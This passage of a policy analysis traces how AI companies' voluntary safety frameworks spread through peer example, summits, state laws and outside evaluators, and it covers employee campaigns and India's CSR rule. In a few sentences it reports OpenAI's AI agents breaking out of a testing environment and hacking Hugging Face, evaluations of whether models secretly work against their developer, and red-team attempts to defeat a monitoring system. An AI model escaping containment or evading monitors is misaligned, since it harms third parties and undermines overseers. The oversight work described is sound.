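METR's list also tests an idea that the climate targets suggested, that companies would find it harder to let a promise lapse if someone published the names of those that had. About a month after the deadline, the list still named NVIDIA as a company without a published policy. NVIDIA published one soon afterwards, though it may have been about to do so anyway. The six signatories that METR named in December had all been on the earlier list too. Being named does a company little harm if its customers and investors never read the list.

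### What the frameworks contain

The published policies also vary in how much they promise. METR found that all twelve described measures to prevent misuse of a released model and had some provision for accountability. But only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which were supposed to be the core of the Seoul promise. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six companies appear on both of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading of the Seoul text, then, six of 20 signatories had put in writing the conditions under which they would halt both development and release.

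Some of the others had imitated the form of a framework more than its substance. Cohere and NVIDIA set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and METR notes that both emphasised risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. xAI's policy describes procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could ignore them without breaking its word.

Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 51%, almost three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic pressure seems to have led companies to adopt frameworks, but not to copy the best one. Developers that imitate a sharing pledge could likewise choose the least demanding version.

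Ratings of companies' conduct show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has long called for slower AI development, has outside reviewers grade developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last, and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Of those three, xAI and Mistral had signed at Seoul and DeepSeek hadn't, so a failing grade didn't indicate whether a company had signed.

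The reviewers' view of xAI also casts doubt on what companies report about themselves. Eight months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI as one of two companies that had put most of their frameworks into practice, based on xAI's own answers to a survey. xAI may have kept to a weak policy or exaggerated how much of it was in place.

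### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies' conduct under an older set of promises varied with when they signed. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these promises.

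OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Companies that signed earlier generally did better than those that signed later. Companies averaged 17% on the commitment to protect their model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Selection would produce this pattern, because companies that already do most of what a pledge requires can sign it immediately. Companies that joined later may have signed because their absence was becoming conspicuous, and then done less. If so, the expectation did influence initially reluctant companies, but mostly by leading them to sign rather than to change their practices.

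The gap could have more innocent explanations. Apple had a year less than OpenAI to act, and some commitments made less sense for a company that wasn't trying to build the most capable models. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and Apple is famously secretive. A company that protected its model weights well but described none of its methods would have scored zero. The low security scores are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than they look, though they show that the public couldn't check whether companies had kept their promises.

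Once payments fall due, a sharing pledge should be easier to check than a promise about security, because a company can publish what it paid and to whom without helping thieves.

### How signatories loosened their promises

Companies have also revised their frameworks, sometimes loosening them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk to test for before releasing a model. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays a report in *Fortune*, adds that OpenAI no longer ruled out releasing a model it classed as a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had forbidden releasing any model above medium risk.

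A month later Anthropic released a model that needed the third level of its safety protections, ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it hadn't fully done so. Anthropic replied that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth. But the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those capabilities, and the new policy left them out.

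The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It had been the first company to make such a pledge. The change came in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By November, METR's *Published company policies* showed version 3.4.

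Anthropic has a reasonable argument for making its safety commitments depend on what rivals do. If a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the dangerous system first, and nobody is safer. The Windfall Clause has a similar weakness if investors prefer companies that haven't signed it. But signatories were supposed to raise the standard for outsiders, and this condition lets one reckless outsider release them from their promise. Similarly, if a sharing pledge lapsed whenever a major rival refused to share, one company's refusal could end everyone else's payments.

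The change also weakens the case for peer influence. Anthropic's framework was the model for the others and the oldest of the six policies that had conditions for halting at both stages in December 2025. It has since become more lenient, so a company deciding whether to promise a pause can now see that the first company to make that promise has reconsidered it.

### Beyond the signatories, in China and Europe

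In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. The signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed at Seoul. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and systems, and be more open, but they didn't promise to publish thresholds at which they would stop.

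The Seoul signatories may have influenced these companies, since Zhipu signed both documents and could have carried the idea from one to the other. But the Chinese Communist Party had called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, so companies that depend on the government's goodwill had reason to respond even without the Seoul commitments.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is a clearer example of an outsider adopting the practice. In July 2025 it published a framework co-written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are much like those in the Western policies. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, had welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government announcement, so the idea probably reached Shanghai at least partly through specialists who knew about both efforts. DiMaggio and Powell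 would call this normative pressure. The laboratory also gave up little by promising caution, since it doesn't compete to sell the most capable model.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding safety duties on any company that puts a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model on the European market. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its signatories must write a safety framework. METR quotes a passage of the Code that requires them to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This passage closely follows companies' voluntary policies.

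According to the European Commission's list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal exempts it from very little, because the AI Act still applies and Meta must show by other means that it meets the same duties. When a law backs a voluntary code, a firm that doesn't sign must still comply but can choose how. Mistral had ignored its promise at Seoul but accepted a similar obligation once European law backed it. Even so, reviewers ranked it last in the 2026 safety index.

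### Three American states

Three states have gone further by requiring a published framework. The table compares their laws. The California entries draw on the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the Illinois entries draw on its *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

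| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits due from 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | Defined by revenue, closely following California | Developers of models above a computing threshold with revenue above $500 million |
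| Taken from the voluntary frameworks | Published framework, risk thresholds, safeguards, regular updates | Transparency duties similar to California's | Published framework, risk assessment, safeguards, security for model weights, use of outside evaluators |
| Added by the legislature | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines | A state office with power to make rules | Yearly independent audits, incident reports, fines |

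These laws apply whether or not a company signed the Seoul commitments. A developer that trains a large enough model and earns enough money must publish a framework and follow it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for repeated ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The risk of a public lawsuit by the state probably worries them more.

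In February 2024, three months before Seoul, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, which at first included outside audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies objected, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. Newsom then appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative, which led to SB 53. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis calls the new bill narrower than SB 1047 and describes a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

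Signatories disagreed about the new bill. OpenAI and others raised concerns. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI development wouldn't wait for Washington to agree on one. A company that already follows a safety framework loses little when its rivals have to follow one too, so it has a selfish reason to support such a law as well as a principled one. A developer that already shared its profits would have the same reason to support a compulsory levy, if the levy were no higher than what it already paid.

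Two more states had similar laws within ten months. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a different test for which companies it covered. Legislators had replaced much of that text with California's by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. New York kept some provisions of its own, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can make further rules. Illinois followed in July with a law that included the independent audits California had dropped.

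One of the two important gaps in these laws is the revenue test. In California, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and a very powerful model but no revenue yet would have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but wouldn't have to publish a framework. A law on sharing profits wouldn't have this problem, since a company without revenue has no profits to share.

The other gap is that legislators let companies decide most of what their frameworks say. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and comply with its own framework, but the developer sets the thresholds. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Illinois will require a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which would expose a similar retreat but not prevent it. An equivalent law on sharing would require every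 developer to publish a profit-sharing policy and follow it, but a company that never signed a pledge could comply with a policy of giving away 0.01%.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI, and his administration wants a single national policy. California still published recommendations for further laws on 18 November 2026, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

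### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A newer promise is a rare case of one developer visibly responding to another. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models were improving. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to bringing independent evaluators into the company. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's. Selection can't easily explain this, because rival firms rarely make such similar promises so close together and Altman was openly answering Amodei. But Amodei influenced what OpenAI promised, and the two companies have since acted rather differently.

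Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

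Outside pressure seems to have partly shaped these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* also questions how independent they can be.

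METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. These reviews are not yet evidence that the new arrangement works, because METR had been publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The arrangement won't be properly tested until METR finds something that Anthropic would prefer not to make public.

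OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "deep access" to models, training data and monitoring systems, as well as discussions with researchers. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

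The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but notes that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't tell the public what it learns about models used only inside OpenAI. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was arguably the main reason for having evaluators inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project was narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said the company was retreating from Altman's commitment.

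OpenAI may still expand the scheme, since it calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. But it presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed this voluntary agreement, which includes independent evaluations, in late September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Accord extended outside evaluation to four companies that hadn't joined the exchange between Amodei and Altman. It also gave OpenAI an easier promise to point to, since an independent evaluation can require far less access than an employee has. Companies that have made a strong pledge may start measuring themselves against a weaker one when it comes later and has more signatories.

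It is also unclear how much OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on the day it signed the agreements. thezvi thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, while ITPro thinks political pressure did. Anthropic's example probably affected the form of OpenAI's response more than the decision to respond. METR may also have influenced both companies, which could make them similar without either copying the other. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a researcher from another organisation.

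### When a promise becomes evidence

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how existing law can make a voluntary promise more costly to break. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims rest on a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state describes as risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

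If the argument about deception succeeds, companies that make promises will have more reason to keep them. Other companies may decide to avoid making any, since a state can't accuse a company of deception over a safety promise it never made. The nuisance claim could apply to any developer, because it depends on the danger, not on a promise. In a negligence case, too, a court may treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even from a company that never agreed to the practice. But a developer that keeps its profits endangers nobody in the sense that these laws recognise, so if it never promised to share them, it is hard to see what a state could sue it for.

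### Peers, summits and statutes

Of the three ways frameworks spread, statute did the most to reach outsiders, because it alone imposes a duty on companies whether or not they agree, although it is too early to show that it has changed what any of them does. More published policies can be credited to the summits. Apart from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 13 companies signed at Seoul in May 2024, and seven of them had published a framework by March 2025. Some of the seven might have done so without a summit, but the rush to publish around the deadline suggests that the meeting mattered for several of them. A summit can also turn outsiders into signatories by inviting them. But Seoul provided no leverage over companies that stayed away, and little over Mistral or Zhipu, which attended and signed.

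Example alone seems to have influenced the fewest companies. It may have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow Anthropic, but all three compete for the same researchers and already talked a good deal about safety. Its larger effect was indirect, through legislation. California legislators could require a "frontier AI framework" because a dozen such documents already existed, and companies that had published one could hardly call the idea unworkable.

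That advantage came with a drawback. The legislature was already moving towards regulation before the Seoul summit, when Wiener's first bill was under discussion, but the version that became law mostly requires large developers to do what the more careful ones were already doing, under thresholds that each chooses for itself. If legislators approached sharing in the same way, they would require every developer to give what the signatories were already giving, and a developer with a windfall would owe whatever its rivals had found affordable before they had one.

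## Employees who press their own firm to match a commitment

Some researchers at a developer that has made no sharing pledge and has no legal duty to share may want it to match a rival's pledge. They can refuse to work on particular projects, criticise the company in public, or resign, perhaps to join the rival at a lower salary. Good researchers are scarce, so any of these actions can hurt the company. A rival's pledge could therefore make it harder for a company that never signed it to avoid sharing.

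Suppose a firm that hasn't signed employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and all of them would leave for a signatory unless their employer paid them 5% more. Keeping them would cost $50 million a year. If the alternative is to share a tenth of its profits, sharing is cheaper only while profits are below $500 million. Above that, raising salaries is cheaper, and in a windfall it would be enormously cheaper. Even if the firm raises pay, engineers can stop a project by refusing to build it, and a public letter from employees may reach customers and legislators.

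### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned. At the start of June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

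The employees got most of what they wanted in about two months. But the contract was small, worth about $9 million according to what Google told its staff, so dropping it cost the company little. That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a potentially much larger contract, a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion. A Google spokesman quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues said the company couldn't be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and a group called the Tech Workers Coalition credited "sustained" pressure from employees. Google also said that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it may have expected to lose the bid anyway.

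Four days after Google withdrew, Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their own company not to bid for the Pentagon contract. This was a direct attempt by employees to make their firm match a competitor's commitment, and it failed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company would keep supplying the military and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, although the Pentagon cancelled it two years later. Google's withdrawal gave Microsoft's employees an example to cite, but it also left Microsoft with one fewer competitor for the contract.

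Something similar happened in early 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A rival's refusal can therefore lead employees to demand the same of their own company while making it more profitable for the company to turn them down.

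In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting its AI principles, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google could change the principles on its own because it had written them itself and had no obligation to anyone else to keep them.

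### Amazon's climate pledge

When Amazon's employees began to organise over climate, its rivals Microsoft and Google already reported their emissions through CDP, the disclosure platform, and Amazon did not. In late 2018 some employees used the shares they had received as pay to file a shareholder resolution asking for a climate plan. More than 8,700 employees eventually signed a letter supporting it, a little over 1% of a workforce made up mostly of warehouse staff. The resolution won about 30% of the vote in May 2019 and failed.

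The employees then called a walkout for 20 September and asked Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, stop selling cloud services that help oil companies find and extract oil, and stop funding politicians who deny climate change. More than 1,500 had said they would take part. On 19 September Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, announced the Climate Pledge, under which Amazon would reach net zero by 2040, and an order for 100,000 electric vans. He refused to stop selling cloud services to the oil companies, and the employees still walked out.

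The employees' campaign most likely made the pledge earlier or more ambitious, rather than causing Amazon to make one at all. Amazon had already promised in February to publish its carbon footprint later that year, and an order for 100,000 vans takes more than a fortnight to plan. The employees had also timed the walkout to coincide with a worldwide climate strike on the eve of a UN climate summit, when any company with a climate announcement would have wanted to make it. Amazon still set the terms of the pledge, and the date was ten years later than the employees had asked for.

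Amazon's emissions in 2024 were roughly a third higher than in 2019. In 2023 the Science Based Targets initiative removed Amazon from its list of committed companies because Amazon hadn't produced a target the initiative could approve. Amazon dismissed two of the campaign's leaders in April 2020, saying they had broken its internal policies. The federal labour board concluded the dismissals were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled the case in 2021, but by then its employees had seen that organising could get them fired.

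### Pacing the Frontier

The largest campaign by AI staff so far asked the government to act. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, urges the United States to work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

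SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build advanced models. They came from nearly a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

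The employers' response was quick and friendly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The Maven protesters had a much cooler reception, but the employees behind this letter also asked much less of the companies. A developer could endorse the letter without cancelling a contract, delaying a model or spending any money.

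It is also hard to say who was pressing whom. A chief executive and a rival's chief scientist signed the letter, so the ordinary employees who signed it were agreeing with their bosses at least as much as pushing them. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked into other companies. Sam Altman said he had felt that breach "viscerally", and he later told a podcast that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He might have said this even without the letter. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, about six weeks after the letter, but he had already signed it and presumably needed no persuading.

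The format of the 2026 letter may be more useful to a sharing campaign than its outcome. As the Axios headline suggests, slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind. In 2018, Microsoft's employees asked their company to give up business that a rival could take. The 2026 letter avoided this problem because employees of many rivals backed a request that would apply to all of those companies. Researchers at several developers could ask their employers to adopt the same sharing pledge, each on condition that the others did, so that no company would lose investors by going first. The pledge still wouldn't cover a developer whose employees didn't join.

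### What workers give up for a responsible employer

All three campaigns were about a company's activities, whereas a sharing pledge is about how it uses its money. There is some direct evidence on whether job seekers care about that. The 38% wage gap that O'Keefe and colleagues cite in favour of the Windfall Clause does appear in their source, but it is a bad guide to how much a pledge would save a firm in wages.

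*Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011) links official pay records for about 109,000 Norwegian employees to surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents named the companies they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. The 38% is the predicted wage gap between a company that everyone who chose it considers socially responsible and one that nobody does. No company in the surveys scored above 88%, so no two of them were that far apart. The 38% is also a difference in log wages, which is equivalent to wages about 32% lower.

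A bigger problem is that the 38% figure doesn't account for industry. Health care has a better reputation than oil and pays less, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. When Nyborg and Zhang adjusted for industry, the gap fell to 24% for men and nearly vanished for women. After they adjusted for other features of the companies, such as their reputation for treating men and women equally, it was 18% for men and about 6% for women. The gap for highly educated men was similar, at 20%. But a preliminary analysis of the pay that the young professionals reported found no clear relationship with social responsibility. These were graduates in fields such as engineering and IT, the group most like AI researchers.

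Even the smaller gaps may not be caused by reputation, because a company that can't match its rivals' salaries has more reason to advertise its good works. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher randomly chooses which applicants hear about the good works.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) reports two experiments. In the first, 434 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, stated the least they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving, which some were told was 1% of its profit, asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents for the rest. This 11% difference was only marginally significant. In the second, 79 freelancers bid for a data-entry job at a real start-up. Those who had read that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average,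 44% less than the $131 average for the others.

The 44% reduction in bids suggests that wages may not push companies into costly pledges. The start-up had told applicants only that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment, without promising to give anything away. If a few warm sentences can lower bids that much, a company has little need to share its profits. The sample was small, and fewer of the people who saw the message lived in the United States than of those who didn't, though the difference in bids remained when Burbano allowed for this.

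Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests that self-interest partly explains the effect. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat its own staff well asked for less pay than those who didn't. An AI researcher with a signed contract and a large salary doesn't need that reassurance.

For their working paper *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They sent the more than 1,100 people who responded letters offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and half of the letters included four sentences saying that the company served charitable clients at cost. The higher wage raised applications by about 32%, and the four sentences by about 24%. They also estimate that the people these sentences attracted were more productive, enough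 for a company with 411 such workers to recover $1 million a year spent on social responsibility.

That is about $2,400 per worker, or roughly a tenth of a full-time wage at those rates. If the proportion were the same for the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example, a pledge costing up to about $100 million a year would pay for itself. That could justify a modest pledge by a developer with modest profits, but it is far less than the $488 billion that O'Keefe and colleagues' hypothetical firm would owe in 2060. Data entry also differs greatly from AI research, where people choose an employer partly for its computing power and their future colleagues.

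One laboratory experiment comes closer to a sharing pledge. *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, Nyborg's review of this research, describes how participants playing employers chose what share of their profits to donate to charity, and those playing workers put in more effort when the share was larger. Nyborg warns that the field is still at an early stage and that having a reputation for responsibility isn't the same as being responsible.

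### Employees who own shares

AI company employees don't appear to have campaigned publicly for their employer to share its profits or equity with the public. They have organised over weapons, surveillance and the pace of AI development, so they know how to campaign. A likely explanation is that sharing profits or equity would cost them money.

The engineers who opposed Project Maven gave up almost nothing when Google dropped a $9 million contract. Employees who press an AI developer to share its profits could lose more, because developers pay their researchers partly in shares. If an employee holds $10 million in shares and her employer promises a tenth of all future profits to the public, the shares should lose about a tenth of their value, provided investors believe the promise. She would in effect have donated $1 million. A Windfall Clause would cost her less today because a windfall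 is unlikely, but it would take the most from employees who joined hoping for one.

The conflict is worst for the people with the most leverage. A senior researcher whom three companies are trying to hire can make demands, but she probably also holds the most stock. Contractors who label data or moderate content own little or none and could support a sharing pledge at no cost to themselves, but the company can replace them easily.

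Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported in July that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were exploring philanthropy. They may not support a sharing campaign, though, because someone who plans to donate half of her shares can choose the causes, whereas a company pledge would reduce the value of her gift and leave the choice to others. Anthropic also matches some employees' share donations, which makes individual giving more attractive.

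Share ownership can also help a campaign. Amazon's employees could file their resolution only because they were shareholders. Very rich employees can afford to lose a tenth of their wealth, and some might think a pledge is worth making to keep the public on the industry's side.

### Leaving and losing leverage

Resignation is an employee's most credible threat, but carrying it out can help the company. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which removes its most determined critics. The dozen employees who resigned over Maven, for example, could no longer join their colleagues in signing protest letters.

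If enough researchers who care about sharing move to companies that have signed a pledge, a company that hasn't signed might face no pressure from its staff. Suppose a fifth of researchers care about sharing and signatories employ half of all researchers. Everyone who cares can work for a signatory, and the outsider can hire from the rest at the usual salary. Its staff will then be people who don't mind its refusal to sign, or who came because its stock carries no obligation. The outsider has to pay more only if it needs some of the researchers who care, either because there are so many of them or because a few have skills that nobody else has.

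Employees also lose leverage when jobs are scarce. Google was hiring fast in 2018. Before it dropped its promise about weapons in 2025, it had cut about 12,000 jobs and, in 2024, dismissed around 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. No revolt on the scale of Maven followed the 2025 change. The war in Ukraine had also made military work more acceptable to some engineers, so fear of losing their jobs can't be the whole explanation.

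Employees of AI companies have another reason to expect their leverage to shrink, because they are building systems meant to do much of their work. The group behind Amazon's climate campaign later wrote a letter on AI, quoted in AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, that accuses Amazon of "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us" and notes that the chief executive expects to employ fewer people.

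A developer is most likely to earn a windfall once AI can do most of the work that scarce researchers do now, and by then few of its employees could hurt it by leaving. Employees who want the developer to share that windfall will therefore have to ask for a pledge while it still needs them. The pledge will also have to be a contract that someone outside the company can enforce after they have gone.

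## When law extends a voluntary practice to everyone: India's 2 percent rule

Since April 2014 India has required companies above a certain size to spend 2% of their profits on social projects, whether or not they had promised to. The government had first asked companies to do something similar voluntarily, so the rule is perhaps the closest precedent for making a sharing pledge binding on firms that never signed it.

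Some Indian business families, such as the Tatas, had given on a large scale for generations. In December 2009 the Ministry of Corporate Affairs published voluntary guidelines on corporate social responsibility (CSR). It asked each company to adopt a CSR policy and set aside money for it, but named no amount. State-owned companies received percentage targets the next year. A 2011 draft of a new company law asked boards only to "make every endeavour" to spend 2% of profit on CSR. The final version, section 135 of the Companies Act 2013, required boards to ensure that their companies spent that amount.

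### Who owes the 2%

A company owes the money if it meets any one of three size tests, which the table gives in crore. A crore is ten million, so ₹10 crore is a little over $1 million. The current thresholds and the government's proposed change come from Mondaq's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposed Changes To Section 135*, and the figures for an earlier bill come from Acuity Law's *India's CSR Regime Set To Expand* (2026).

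| Test | Current law | Bill of December 2025 | Government bill of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth | ₹500 crore | ₹100 crore | ₹500 crore |
| Turnover | ₹1,000 crore | ₹500 crore | ₹1,000 crore |
| Net profit | ₹5 crore | ₹3 crore | ₹10 crore |

The 2% applies to average net profit over the three preceding years, so the rule responds slowly to a windfall. If a company's yearly profit jumps from ₹10 crore to ₹1,000 crore and stays there, it owes ₹6.8 crore the following year, ₹13.4 crore the year after, and the full ₹20 crore only in the third.

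The two bills would move the profit threshold in opposite directions, but any AI developer with a windfall would meet either threshold. Such a company would be affected more by another clause in the government's bill, which would let the government exempt whole classes of companies, according to AZB & Partners' *Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Introduced* (2026). A rich industry can lobby one ministry more easily than a whole legislature. A parliamentary committee objected in August that only Parliament should have that power, according to The Pioneer's *Parliamentary panel suggests recommendations on corporate laws amendment bill* (2026).

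The rule also leaves out the profits of a company's overseas branches, and nearly all the spending has to take place in India. The company chooses the projects within a broad list of causes and may run them through its own foundation. A country with a leading AI developer could write its law to cover worldwide profits, but if it copied India's limits on where the money goes, people abroad who lost work to AI would get little or nothing.

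For the first several years, a company that spent too little only had to explain why in its annual report. In 2019 Parliament approved prison terms for officers of companies that broke stricter new rules. Businesses protested, the government never brought the prison terms into force, and Parliament replaced them with financial penalties that took effect in January 2021. A company must now transfer unspent money to an approved public fund, or to a special account if a project is still under way. If it doesn't, the penalty is twice the amount it failed to transfer or ₹1 crore, whichever is less. A company that withheld ₹100 crore would therefore risk a penalty of only ₹1 crore, though it would still owe the ₹100 crore.

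### Companies that gave less after the law

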